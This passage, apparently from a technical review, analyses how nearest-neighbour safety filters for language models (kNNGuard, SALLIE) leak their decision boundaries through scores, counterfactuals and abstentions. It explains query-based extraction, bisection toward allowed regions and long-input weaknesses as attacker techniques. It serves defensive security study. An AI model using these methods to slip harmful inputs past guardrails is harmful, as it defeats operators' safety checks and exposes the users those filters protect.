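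The same scores help an attacker evade the classifier. At (3,1), the score is 0.749. Moving 0.1 to the left lowers it to 0.737, and moving 0.1 down raises it to 0.753, so the attacker should move left and slightly up. Under label-only access, all three queries return "blocked", so the attacker can't tell which way to move. In D dimensions, D + 1 scores are enough to estimate the direction in which the score falls fastest.

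An unweighted vote reveals less because it takes only a few values. With 13 neighbours, the score has 14 possible values and carries at most 3.8 bits. SALLIE's 80 votes give 81 possible values, or at most 6.3 bits. The score still changes whenever a safe neighbour replaces an unsafe one, even far from the threshold, so it exposes bisectors that never affect a decision.

A score with four decimal places can carry up to 13.3 bits. For a bank of 100 examples in 384 dimensions, the counting argument put the minimum at about 380,000 yes-or-no answers. With such scores, the minimum falls to about 29,000, though no known attack reaches it. It is also unclear how much rounding protects a bank. Dickerson and colleagues left open whether approximate distances allow efficient copying even in two dimensions.

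### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would have reversed the decision. Lenders can use one to tell a rejected applicant how much more income would have secured the loan. For a safety filter, the counterfactual of a blocked input is the nearest allowed input, so an operator who provided counterfactuals would be giving users evasions, at least in vector space.

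The closest counterfactual also reveals the boundary's orientation. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that, for straight-line distance and a smooth boundary, the line from an input to its closest counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle. In the single-neighbour version of the four-point example, the blocked input (3,1) has its counterfactual at (2,1). The step between them is horizontal, so the boundary there is the vertical line x = 2. One response gives the edge, which took 20 bisection queries to approximate.

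The attacker can misplace the boundary near a corner. The closest allowed point to (3,3) is (2,2), where two edges meet, and the same reasoning would wrongly put the boundary along x + y = 4. The attacker would notice the error after checking a few nearby labels.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of queries needed to extract a classifier with a single flat boundary depends on how the operator measures distance when choosing a counterfactual. With straight-line distance, one counterfactual gives the boundary exactly, and one label shows which side is which. If the operator instead adds up the sizes of the changes to all the coordinates, the smallest change can always alter just one coordinate, so it doesn't reveal the boundary's tilt in the others. The paper's method then needs D + 1 counterfactuals in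 D dimensions, or 385 in 384 dimensions. Some operators return "robust" counterfactuals, which lie a fixed distance beyond the boundary so that small errors do not undo the change. These roughly double the number of queries, assuming the attacker knows that distance.

Approximating a curved boundary takes many flat pieces. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that, for a smooth convex allowed region, the expected error of a copy built from n counterfactuals shrinks like n^(−2/(d−1)), where d is the number of dimensions. In three dimensions this is 1/n. In 384 dimensions, reducing the error tenfold would take about 10^191 times as many counterfactuals, so the guarantee is useless there. A single-neighbour filter is easier to copy in this respect because its boundary has a finite number of flat pieces.

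Attackers can also train a copy on counterfactuals without doing any geometry. Earlier attacks treated counterfactuals as ordinary labelled examples, but training tends to push a boundary away from the training examples, so the copy's boundary was misplaced. Dissanayake and Dutta instead trained the copy to treat each counterfactual as a point on the boundary, which gave higher fidelity on four real datasets.

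An operator may not be able to compute exact counterfactuals for a filter that uses many neighbours. Barceló and colleagues show that, for an unweighted vote with straight-line distance, computing time is polynomial in the size of the bank if k is fixed. The exponent grows with k, however, and this is probably unavoidable. When distance is the sum of coordinate changes, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But with a single neighbour, standard solvers took under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples.

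### Abstaining at random or near the boundary

In the preprint *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, Gaikwad (2026) argues that the effect of abstaining, which withholds the label, depends on when the filter abstains and what the attacker already knows.

Gaikwad's example is a fraud filter that gives each transaction a risk between 0 and 1 and accepts it if the risk is below a hidden cut-off. The filter may abstain on 30% of ordinary transactions. Suppose their risks are spread evenly and the cut-off is 0.6. Under random abstention, the filter abstains on each query with probability 0.3, whatever its risk. Under near-boundary abstention, it abstains whenever the risk is within 0.15 of the cut-off (between 0.45 and 0.75).

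A fraudster who knows the cut-off wants a transaction with a risk of 0.59 accepted. Random abstention barely slows this down, because each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 and at least one of three attempts succeeds 97% of the time. Near-boundary abstention blocks the transaction however often the fraudster tries, because the filter accepts nothing above 0.45. In a safety filter, the same rule would force an attacker to move a harmful input further into the allowed region, where it is harder to keep the request intact.

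An abstention under the near-boundary rule helps an attacker locate an unknown cut-off, whereas a random abstention does not. If the filter abstains at 0.5, the cut-off must lie between 0.35 and 0.65. The attacker can then use bisection to find the point where answers change from "accept" to "abstain", and add 0.15 to get the cut-off. This takes ten queries in all to locate the cut-off to within 0.001.

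In this one-feature case, however, the clue helps the attacker little. Under random abstention, the attacker can bisect using the labels alone and repeat any unanswered query, which takes about 14 queries on average. Gaikwad acknowledges that an attacker who chooses queries can do about equally well under either rule here. Only a learner limited to randomly drawn transactions needs on the order of 1/ε queries.

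### When the two rules differ

For classifiers with many features, Gaikwad derives a worst-case rate of Θ(d/ε) queries under random abstention and Θ(d log(1/ε)) under near-boundary abstention. Here d is the VC dimension, ε is the error allowed in the copy, and Θ means "proportional to", ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. With d = 385 and ε = 0.01, the expressions equal 38,500 and about 2,600, before multiplying by unknown constants.

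The gap disappears when labels alone quickly narrow down the possible boundaries. The full rate under random abstention is d × θ × log(1/ε), divided by the share of queries answered, where θ is the disagreement coefficient. In the worst case θ is about 1/ε, which produces the gap. For flat boundaries and inputs that follow a bell curve or a similar distribution, θ stays constant and the two rates match.

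The faster rate also requires the decision to change only once along certain search lines. The abstention zone must also be no wider than roughly the precision the attacker wants, because an abstention cannot locate the boundary more finely than the zone's width. The fraud filter's zone is far too wide for this theorem to apply at ε = 0.001. The attacker gets around that only by knowing the zone's exact width and finding its sharp edge.

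The proofs are weaker evidence of a large gap when the attacker can submit any input. The lower bound for random abstention relies on d critical points that a learner sampling from ordinary traffic rarely sees, but an attacker who knows where they are can query each one directly. The proof of the faster rate also uses bisection, which would work just as well under random abstention except that the attacker would have to repeat some queries. The factor of 1/ε therefore comes mostly from choosing queries rather than sampling them.

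Nearest-neighbour filters generally violate the condition that decisions change only once along a line. With a fifth, safe example at (20,20), a line from (0,0) through (6,6) to (20,20) passes from allowed to blocked and back to allowed. Gaikwad does not know the correct rate for such boundaries. In tests on synthetic boundaries built from similarity to several centres, which resemble distance-weighted votes, the number of queries grew roughly like d/√ε.

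Even so, near-boundary abstention can help an attacker find small allowed pockets. If a pocket has area 1 and lies in a square of side 100, random queries hit it about once in 10,000 attempts. If the pocket is square and the filter abstains within one unit of its boundary, the pocket and its surrounding zone cover about 8.1 units of area, and about one random query in 1,230 lands there. The effect grows with the number of dimensions. For a ball of radius 1 in ten dimensions, a one-unit zone makes the target 1,024 times larger. This follows from geometry, and Gaikwad's experiments do not test it.

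Neither rule discloses strictly more than the other. An attacker cannot compute near-boundary answers from random ones, because random answers don't depend on distance. Nor can an attacker compute random answers from near-boundary ones, because the near-boundary rule hides labels that the random rule would sometimes return. Mixing the rules removes most of the protection against someone who knows the boundary. Even if the filter uses the random rule on one query in ten and the near-boundary rule on the rest, that person needs about 14 attempts on average to get an input accepted.

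### The experiments on seven tasks

Gaikwad tested extraction on seven classification tasks. Both the target models and the attacker's copies were logistic regressions, which have a single flat boundary. In one condition, the attacker sent random queries and received only labels. In the other, the attacker also received a counterfactual, the closest point on the opposite side of the boundary. The four text tasks used a MiniLM-L6 encoder with 384 outputs, like the one in kNNGuard's second branch. The table shows the factor by which counterfactuals reduced the number of queries needed to reach 98% fidelity.

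| Task | Input dimensions | Reduction in queries |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 384 | 200 times |
| Toxic comments | 384 | 200 times |
| Type of question | 384 | 40 times |
| Income | 68 | More than 25 times |
| Images of clothing | 784 | About 10 times |
| Sports news | 384 | About 5 times |
| Images of digits | 784 | About 5 times |

The preprint's abstract describes the 200-fold figure as a gain over a published label-only attack, but the comparison was with random queries. The published attack, ActiveThief, chooses its queries, and Gaikwad ran it only on the income task. There, counterfactuals gave an error about three times lower than ActiveThief's after 200 queries and six times lower after 1,000.

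These results concern counterfactuals, which reveal much more than an abstention does. The results probably understate what counterfactuals reveal, because the attacker used them only as training examples. Otto and colleagues' theorem implies that the attacker could have recovered each of these flat boundaries almost exactly from one counterfactual and one label.

Gaikwad tested abstention against an attacker who already knew the boundary, on the income and question tasks. With up to 50 queries, this attacker always succeeded against random abstention at 30% and never against near-boundary abstention. The attacker's failure follows from the set-up, since every input the attacker could use lay inside the abstention zone. The zone also covered about 90% of the held-out inputs, so the near-boundary rule abstained on roughly three times as many of them as the random rule.

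## What changes when the attacker can submit only text?

The query counts so far apply to an attacker who can place a query at any point in vector space. An attacker who can submit only text chooses the text, but the encoder determines its vector, so the attacker loses the fine control that bisection depends on. How much this protects the filter depends on what the filter returns and on whether the attacker can also run the encoder.

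### Most vectors have no text

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10^44 sequences of ten tokens. kNNGuard's sentence encoder has 384 output coordinates, which allow 2^384, or about 4 × 10^115, combinations of plus and minus signs. Even if every ten-token sequence produced a different sign combination, fewer than one in 10^70 of the combinations would be reached. Longer texts can reach more of the space, but under any length limit their number is still finite.

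Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study methods for proving that a classifier gives the same label throughout a region of embedding space around known sentences. Such a proof covers infinitely many vectors, but usually only a tiny fraction of them correspond to valid sentences. They call this mismatch the embedding gap. They also use the term for a different problem, that an encoder can place sentences with different meanings close together.

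The gap limits how precisely an attacker can locate the edge, but it also reduces the precision they need. In the four-point example, if the only texts near the edge x = 2 have vectors at (1.6, 0.5) and (2.7, 0.4), the filter allows the first and blocks the second. The attacker learns only that the edge lies somewhere in a gap 1.1 units wide, whereas ten freely chosen vectors narrowed it down to about 0.005. But a copy with its edge at 1.7 or 2.6 would still classify both texts as the filter does, and no other text falls between them.

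The estimate of 2.8 million queries for reconstructing an idealised filter is therefore a poor guide to how many queries a text-only attack needs. An attacker who only wants the labels of 10,000 particular texts can get them with 10,000 queries, but one who wants the exact boundary may be unable to recover it with any number of queries.

### Bisection runs out of sentences

Bisection needs a query halfway between two others, but there may be no text there. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, show what happens with SONAR, an encoder that comes with a decoder for turning vectors back into text. They took the vectors of "I like to run in the park" and "I like to walk in the library" and decoded evenly spaced points on the segment between them:

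| Share of the way to the second sentence | Decoded text |
|---|---|
| 25% | I like to run in the park. |
| 50% | I like to walk in the park. |
| 75% | I like to walk in the library. |

When the attacker bisects this segment, the first midpoint decodes to a new sentence. The next midpoint, in either half, decodes to one of the original sentences, whose label the attacker already has. The filter also re-encodes the decoded sentence, so even the first query tests that sentence's own vector, which may not be the exact midpoint.

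Points between longer sentences can decode to nonsense. Kersting and colleagues decoded a point roughly midway between a sentence about a well-planned journey and one about a badly planned journey, and got a sentence about a "pernicious intercontinental journey" that was "not aware" of obstacles. *Natural Language Multitasking* (2018) reports non-words in some interpolated sentences. The writing tool in *Exploring Empty Spaces* (2024) uses a language model to repair the grammar of its decoded text, which may move the text further from the intended point.

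The attacker can still run a cruder search. They can take a list of texts that changes gradually from an allowed one to a blocked one, and repeatedly halve it until they find two adjacent texts with different labels. The boundary passes between the vectors of those two texts, but the attacker can't locate it more precisely without another text in between. So they generally can't get the 384 precise boundary points needed to reconstruct one flat piece.

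When the attacker can submit only text, the attack is closer to ordinary machine learning. The attacker chooses texts from a pool, submits them and trains a copy of the classifier on the returned labels. Choosing carefully can save many queries if the pool has many texts close to the boundary. It helps less when there are few such texts, as in the circle example, where a learner limited to existing locations had to test them one by one.

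### Small edits can cause large or small moves

The attacker also can't assume that a small edit to a text moves its vector only slightly, or that a large change in meaning moves it far. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) tested how well encoders match edited claims to the fact-checks that address them. Changing only the letter case clearly reduced performance for encoders with case-sensitive tokenizers, but had little or no effect on the others.

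Encoders also differ in how they respond to negation. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tested whether encoders detect changes of meaning, and they failed in about 29% of cases involving negation. Sentence-T5 did well in that test, but its strong reaction to negation was a weakness in *When Claims Evolve* because it made negated claims harder to match to their fact-checks. Neither test involved a safety filter, but a nearest-neighbour filter would inherit these properties from its encoder.

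Kersting and colleagues also shifted the vector of a sentence about regulatory costs by about 0.03, a tenth of the largest distance at which their method looks for neighbours, and decoded the results back into text. The decoded sentences kept nearly the same wording, but in one of them a cost range of "$7.7 to $87 million" became "$7,700 to $8,700". If a filter's encoder behaves similarly, two texts that differ in an important detail may have vectors too close for the boundary to separate.

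### Distances still leak through text

Restricting the attacker to text protects the stored examples much less if the filter returns distances. The attacker can locate a stored example by solving linear equations, which require knowing the query vectors but not choosing them freely. An attacker who can run the encoder can compute those vectors, and so needs no more queries than one who can submit any vector, as long as no text's vector is a weighted sum of the others. With cosine distance, that is 384 queries.

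Rounding the distances may be a bigger problem when the attacker can submit only text than when they can submit any vector. If the filter returns only the distance to the nearest example, all 384 texts must be closer to that example than to any other. Their vectors will then point in similar directions, which makes the solution sensitive to small errors in the distances.

A counterfactual explanation is less precise when the attacker can submit only text, because the counterfactual must be a text to be useful. There may be no text that maps to the nearest allowed vector, and the line from the query to the nearest allowed text may not be perpendicular to the boundary. Gaikwad's experiments on a frozen text encoder do not measure this loss of precision, because their counterfactuals were points in vector space.

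### Three levels of access to the encoder

| Encoder | What the attacker can compute without querying | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|
| Public sentence encoder | The vector of any text, and the distance between any two texts | The bank, its labels, the number of neighbours and the threshold |
| Public language model with a secret system prompt or choice of layers | Hidden states at every layer, but only under a guessed prompt if the real one is secret | The same, plus the prompt or layers and the bank's mean and standard deviation |
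| Private encoder | Vectors from a substitute encoder only | The same, plus the encoder itself |

With a public sentence encoder, the attacker can encode a large collection of texts, find groups that lie close together, and query only the texts whose labels would be informative. They can also encode guesses at the examples in the bank. Ronchetti took the moderation examples from Aegis-2.0, a public dataset, and an operator who did the same would give the attacker a list of candidates.

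Using a language model adds settings that the operator can keep secret. Abdelfattah and colleagues describe one, an optional system prompt that kNNGuard puts before every input and every bank example. In the version Ronchetti tested, the prompt instructs the model to classify allowed inputs as on-topic and rejected ones as off-topic. The prompt's wording changes the hidden states, so an attacker who doesn't know it computes different vectors from the filter's. It is unclear how closely the attacker would have to guess the wording to get similar neighbours.

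Keeping the choice of layers secret probably adds little protection. The attacker can compute the hidden states at every layer in one pass through the model. There are about 28 million ways to choose nine of the 32 layers in Qwen3.5-4B, one of Ronchetti's two models, which amounts to less than 25 bits of secrecy. An operator who keeps the default of evenly spaced layers leaves far fewer possibilities.

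The standardisation step is harder to reproduce because it uses the bank's own mean and standard deviation. Even an attacker who knows the model, prompt and layers can't compute the final coordinates exactly without the bank. They could estimate the mean and standard deviation from similar texts, though nobody appears to have tested how well this works.

These secrets do not protect kNNGuard's other branch, which uses a sentence encoder. The encoder receives the raw text without the system prompt, and its vectors are not standardised against the bank. In the default design, the attacker can therefore compute exact coordinates for one of the two scores used in each decision.

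An attacker who sees only "allowed" or "blocked" has no hidden states to work from. If hidden states did leak, they would also disclose the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different texts produce different hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) accepts this for GPT-2 and treats recovering the text efficiently as the remaining difficulty.

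If the encoder is private, the attacker can compute vectors only with a substitute encoder, which may rank neighbours quite differently. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) compared 19 text-retrieval encoders and found that, on two datasets, most pairs had almost no passages in common in their top ten. This result probably overstates the difficulty for an attacker, because a bank of 100 examples contains far fewer possible neighbours, and the classifier can block the same input under both encoders even if they retrieve different unsafe examples.

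*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method for translating one encoder's vectors into another's without any texts encoded by both. For one pair of encoders, the translated vector was closest to the correct text's vector about 99% of the time, in batches of 8,192 texts. But the method needs a collection of vectors from the private encoder, which an attacker could get from a stolen vector database but not from label-only access.

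Keeping the encoder private does not prevent extraction, because the attacker can train any text classifier on the filter's answers without reproducing the filter's vector space. It does stop the attacker from making geometric calculations without querying the filter, so extraction probably takes more queries, but the sources give no figure for how many more.

### What happened on long inputs

Ronchetti's audit of kNNGuard shows that a boundary built from short texts can fail on long ones. Every example in kNNGuard's bank was at most 256 tokens long. Ronchetti tested the classifier on separate sets of short inputs (up to 256 tokens), medium inputs (up to 1,000) and long inputs (up to 6,459). On content moderation, the hidden-state branch's AUROC, averaged over two models, fell from 0.742 on short inputs to 0.554 on long ones (95% confidence interval 0.501 to 0.601), where guessing would give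 0.5.

The fused score fell much less, from 0.778 to 0.721, because the sentence encoder still worked fairly well. That encoder discards everything after the first 256 tokens, but in this dataset the harmful topic was usually recognisable throughout the text. Truncation was a serious problem when the relevant part came later, as in the hallucination test, where every long input had its question and answer after the cut-off.

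Ronchetti attributes the hidden-state failure partly to a shift in the vectors as inputs get longer. In the hallucination test with Qwen3.5-4B, the cosine similarity between the bank's average safe vector and the average vector of new safe inputs was 0.840 for short inputs, 0.179 for medium ones and 0.255 for long ones, so the shift does not grow steadily with length. The mean distance to the 13 nearest neighbours rose from 0.706 to 0.869.

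A shift caused by input length can hide the difference between safe and unsafe inputs. Suppose a short safe input has the standardised vector (0, 1) and a short unsafe input has (0, −1). Their cosine distance is 2, the largest possible. If added length increases the first coordinate of both by 5, the vectors become (5, 1) and (5, −1), and the distance falls to about 0.08. The two inputs will then tend to have the same neighbours and get the same label, although the second coordinate, which distinguishes them, has not changed.

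Ronchetti also blames dilution, since a single final vector has to represent thousands of tokens. The remedies address both causes. Using a second bank of examples longer than 512 tokens gave these results on long moderation inputs:

| Part of kNNGuard | AUROC with short bank | AUROC with long bank |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.554 | 0.722 |
| Sentence encoder | 0.785 | 0.894 |
| Fused score | 0.721 | 0.886 |

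The sentence encoder processes at most 256 tokens of any text, yet longer bank examples improved its results considerably. This suggests that length was not the only mismatch, and the long examples probably also resembled the long inputs in content and style. Length could still explain some of the improvement, because many short examples may have been well below the 256-token limit.

Scoring the hidden state at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised that branch's AUROC further, to 0.828. This also changes what an attacker can learn from a label, because one text supplies several vectors and the attacker cannot tell from a block which of them caused it.

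The boundary is therefore least reliable for inputs unlike those in the bank. Inputs can be unfamiliar in ways other than length, and the bank's labels may also reflect something other than harm. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies linear classifiers that detect injected instructions from a model's hidden states. In the standard test, a simple classifier that used only text lengths and the position in the conversation reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

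The hidden-state classifiers still flagged a median of 80% of the same conversations after the injection was removed. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data and using a slightly different classifier reduced this to 17%. A nearest-neighbour filter could make the same mistake if its unsafe examples were consistently longer than its safe ones, or formatted differently. Long inputs are also a problem for trained guardrails such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose long-context failures *LongGuard* (2026) examines.

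### Poor accuracy is different from leakage

An AUROC near 0.5 does not indicate how easily an attacker could copy the filter's decisions. A filter that blocked every text with an even number of letters would be useless for safety, yet an attacker could work out its rule from a few dozen answers. A highly accurate filter could leak just as quickly if its boundary were simple.

Ronchetti's audit compares scores on fixed sets of inputs without choosing a threshold. It does not measure leakage, because it neither traces a decision boundary nor counts the queries needed to find one. The failure still matters to an attacker because wrongly allowed inputs are easier to find by chance where errors are common.

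A copy's fidelity can also vary with the kind of input. A copy trained on answers to short texts may match the filter closely on other short texts but poorly on long ones, especially if the filter switches to a second bank above 256 tokens. In that design, one extra token can change all 100 examples used for a decision, and answers to texts on one side of the limit reveal little about the decision boundary on the other side.

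## What have experiments measured?

Two searches of a large preprint archive found no experiment in which someone queried a nearest-neighbour safety classifier, built a copy from its answers and measured how well the copy matched the original. Such an experiment would provide the most direct evidence of leakage. The searches were narrow and could have missed work that appeared elsewhere or used different terms.

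The main published results on these filters concern accuracy and speed. Abdelfattah and colleagues measured kNNGuard's F1 and running time, and analysed the effects of its system prompt and choice of layers. Ronchetti measured how well it ranks inputs of different lengths. Both used fixed sets of test inputs, whereas an attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. Gaikwad ran seven extraction tasks, four of which used a text encoder like kNNGuard's, but the classifiers had a single flat boundary.

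Azov and colleagues tested the SALLIE filter on a model they had not used to choose any of the filter's settings except the threshold. Before any adjustment, the filter's F1 was 0.62 for text and 0.68 for images. Changing only the threshold raised F1 to 0.79 and 0.98. The stored examples and the distances stayed the same, so the new threshold must have changed how the filter classified many inputs. This matters for the design of extraction experiments, because a copy trained on the filter's answers at one threshold could become inaccurate as soon as the operator changes the threshold.

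### How to judge a copy

On realistic traffic, a useless copy can have even higher fidelity than it did in the four-point example. Suppose 1% of a chat service's traffic is malicious, and the filter catches 61% of it while wrongly blocking 0.5% of everything else. Those two filter rates are roughly SALLIE's on text jailbreaks and harmless text. The filter then blocks about 1.1% of all inputs, so a copy that allows everything has a fidelity of 98.9%.

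A copy can also be accurate on ordinary inputs but inaccurate near the boundary, where an attacker most needs accuracy. Suppose a filter allows inputs with x below 2, and an experimenter tests two copies on 1,000 inputs. Of these, 960 lie more than 0.1 from the boundary, and the other 40 are evenly spread between x = 1.9 and x = 2.1. One copy puts the boundary at 1.9 and the other at 2.1.

| Measure | Copy with edge at 1.9 | Copy with edge at 2.1 |
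|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on all 1,000 inputs | 98% | 98% |
| Fidelity within 0.1 of the true edge | 50% | 50% |
| Distance between the copy's edge and the true edge | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Inputs that the copy allows but the filter blocks | 0 | 20 |

Near the decision boundary, both copies are no more accurate than chance. But an attacker who uses the first copy to choose inputs will never be blocked unexpectedly, while one who uses the second would be misled on 20 inputs. The direction of the errors matters as much as their number, and none of the first three measures captures it.

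Near-boundary fidelity also depends on how wide a band the experimenter examines. If the band held 400 of the inputs, the same 20 errors would give a fidelity of 95% instead of 50%. Anyone comparing two attacks has to fix the width in advance.

*Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* (2025) defines such a band for classifiers with two input coordinates as all points within a distance ε of the boundary. It measures accuracy as the average distance between the true and estimated boundaries, which the method is designed to keep small while using few queries.

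An average distance measured only from the copy to the original can fail to reveal a missing region. In the five-point bank with a second safe example at (20,20), a copy may contain only the two correct edges near the origin. Every point on the copy's boundary then lies on the true boundary, so the distance error is zero. Measuring from the original to the copy reveals the missing allowed region. This requires knowing the true boundary, which someone who runs the filter and holds its reference bank can determine.

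For filters that return scores, some researchers compare the copy's scores with the original's. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) gives its attacker 500 queries and measures fidelity by R², which is 1 if the copy reproduces the original's outputs exactly and falls as the squared errors grow relative to the variation in those outputs. A high R² does not guarantee matching decisions. If a filter's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the copy's scores are all 0.02 too high, R² is above 0.99, but the copy blocks allowed inputs whose original scores are less than 0.02 below the threshold.

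The test inputs must also be absent from the attacker's queries, or the copy's score will include answers it has memorised. Ronchetti took a similar precaution with kNNGuard, removing from its moderation test set any prompt that matched a prompt in the bank exactly or shared its first 200 characters.

### Copying a nearest-neighbour classifier of digits

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, copied an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier using only the labels it returned. The classifier stored 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave each new image the label of the nearest stored image. Each image had 784 pixels and one of ten labels. The attacker started with 100 digit images and did not know the classifier's type or which images it stored.

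The attack works in rounds:

1. The attacker trains a rough copy on the images labelled so far.
2. For each image, the attacker works out which small pixel changes would most affect the copy's output for its label, and makes a new image with those changes.
3. The classifier labels the new images, and the attacker adds them to the training set.

Each image produces another, so the training set doubles in each round. Papernot and colleagues tested two refinements. The first reverses the direction of the pixel changes every three rounds. The second alters 400 randomly chosen images instead of the whole set from the fourth round on. The table shows the share of test images on which each copy agreed with the nearest-neighbour classifier.

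| Method | Queries in ten rounds | Neural-network copy | Logistic-regression copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 102,400 | 81.8% | 70.7% |
| With reversals | 102,400 | 85.7% | 71.0% |
| With reversals and random selection | 3,600 | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The agreement figures come from round nine, when the paper's formula gives 51,200 queries without random selection and 3,200 with it. By either count, random selection cut the number of queries by more than 90% and lowered the neural network's agreement by about three percentage points. Logistic regression's agreement stayed near 71% whatever the method, probably because it separates any two digits with a single flat surface and cannot follow a boundary made of many pieces.

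These copies mostly learned to recognise digits, which the original classifier could also do. They did not reconstruct the classifier's boundary in any detail. A choice among ten labels carries at most 3.3 bits, so 3,600 answers carry at most about 12,000 bits, or a quarter of a bit per stored image.

An attacker with their own labelled digits could have beaten every figure in the table without querying the classifier. Simple methods routinely reach 95% accuracy on MNIST, and two classifiers that each label 95% of the digits correctly must agree on at least 90% of them. The experiment shows how far an attacker can get with 100 images and a supply of labels, not how much of one particular boundary leaks.

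The same problem would arise with a safety filter. An attacker could train a classifier on a public moderation dataset, and it would agree with the operator's filter on many inputs before the first query. An extraction experiment would need to report how much the queries increased that agreement.

The result is also consistent with the lower bound of Głuch and Urbanke, although 3,600 queries is far fewer than one per stored image. Their theorem concerns an attacker who must do nearly as much damage as someone who knows the stored examples, which is much harder than agreeing on 82% of ordinary digits.

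### From a copy to an evasion

Papernot and colleagues also tested whether images altered to fool one type of classifier would fool other types. They found that such images fooled nearest-neighbour classifiers and neural networks less often than logistic regression, support vector machines and decision trees. The attackers had full knowledge of the first classifier, so the test does not show how well an extracted copy would work for making such images.

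Experiments tested the complete attack, in which a copy built from labels guides the evasion, on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries, Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96% of the altered images and Google's mislabelled 89%. Amazon's documentation indicated that its service used logistic regression, and Google had not disclosed its method, so these results are not evidence about nearest-neighbour classifiers.

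Later work on label-only copying has mostly improved the choice of queries. *Marich* (2023) selects them from public data and does not need to know the target's design. In one set of tests, it attacked classifiers trained on one image collection by sending images from another, with different categories. None of its targets were nearest-neighbour classifiers, but the approach suits an attacker who can submit only text, because every query is a real input rather than an invented vector that must be turned back into words.

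*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) groups attacks by their source of information. These sources include a model's answers to queries, outside data, physical side channels and gradients (the rates at which outputs change with inputs or parameters). Otto and colleagues note that, for many classes of model, nobody has yet established theoretically how many queries a complete extraction requires.

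### The smallest change that crosses the boundary

Other experiments measure how far an input lies from the boundary. In *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021) searched for the smallest change to an input that alters a nearest-neighbour classifier's decision. Their method assumes full knowledge of the stored examples, so it counts no queries and does not measure leakage, but it does provide a baseline for comparing evasion attacks. For the blocked input at (3,1) in the four-point example, the smallest change is 1 unit, and bisection came within about 0.05 of it.

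When the classifier uses several neighbours, the method divides space into cells within which the k nearest examples stay the same, so an unweighted vote cannot change inside a cell. The search starts in the input's cell and repeatedly crosses the closest uncrossed wall, checking the vote on the other side. When that wall leads to a cell with a different decision, the distance to it is the smallest change to the input that can alter the decision.

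The search can be slow because there are so many cells. A bank of 100 examples has about 7 × 10^15 possible lists of 13 neighbours, and each cell can have up to 1,131 walls. The search needs to visit only the cells near the input, but even that can take too long. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments with an approximate version, which considers only some of the nearby examples and may miss the closest crossing.

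The method was tested on seven datasets, with 100 test inputs per run and three, five or seven neighbours. It found smaller changes than three earlier methods on all seven datasets with three and five neighbours, and on four of the seven with seven neighbours. Its average advantage over the best earlier method was 11% with three neighbours, 8% with five and 4% with seven, but it sometimes took about ten times as long as the second-best method. The table gives the mean size of the change on four datasets, and sizes are comparable only within a row.

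| Dataset | New method, 3 neighbours | New method, 7 neighbours | Weakest earlier method, 7 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.0786 | 0.1202 | 0.2005 |
| Forest cover | 0.1448 | 0.2153 | 0.3335 |
| Letters | 0.1091 | 0.1151 | 0.1637 |
| Artificial clusters | 0.0426 | 0.0425 | 0.2204 |

Every change in the table alters the decision, so the true minimum is no larger than the change listed. For the artificial clusters, an operator who relied on the weakest method would have estimated that the boundary was more than five times as far from a typical input as it really was. The new method's advantage was greatest when the classes overlapped, which could matter for a safety bank because operators have good reason to include harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

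Using more neighbours seems to move the boundary away from typical inputs in some datasets. The mean change for the diabetes records grew by about half between three and seven neighbours, but for the artificial clusters it did not grow. Some of the growth may come from the search, because it has more cells to examine and so may miss more close crossings.

Finding the smallest change that flips a decision is the same problem as finding the closest counterfactual, which Barceló and colleagues analysed in 2025. Vidal and Ferry note that many such problems are NP-hard, but that general-purpose solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. An operator might therefore be able to compute exact distances for a small bank. The method would need changes before it could be used on kNNGuard, because kNNGuard's distance-weighted vote can change inside a cell and its decision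 combines ten vector spaces.

### Evidence from other guardrails

Researchers have also studied the extraction of other language-model guardrails, as in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025). Such results may not apply to nearest-neighbour filters, because how closely a copy matches its target can depend heavily on the type of target. Papernot and colleagues trained neural networks to copy different classifiers, using the same digits, copying method and number of queries for each. The copies agreed with a neural network on 89% of test images, a nearest-neighbour classifier on 86% and a decision tree on 61%.

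A fine-tuned guardrail uses the same parameters for every input, so its answers in one region can help predict its answers in another. A nearest-neighbour filter classifies each input by a few nearby examples. Copying it could be slower, because an attacker may have to explore distant parts of the boundary separately, as in the setting that Głuch and Urbanke studied.

However, kNNGuard's bank is small, and an attacker who identifies its public encoder or guesses where its examples came from can do much of the copying without sending queries. A fine-tuned guardrail with secret weights offers no equivalent shortcut. Which of these effects is larger probably depends on bank size, since a filter with a bank as large as SALLIE's has far more local detail to copy.

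## Can queries expose the stored examples, and can differential privacy protect them?

Exposing the stored examples could be a serious breach of privacy even if nobody evaded the filter, because they may include real users' messages, such as conversations about self-harm. Anyone who has all the examples, the encoder and the settings can compute the decision boundary, but the boundary alone isn't enough to recover the examples.

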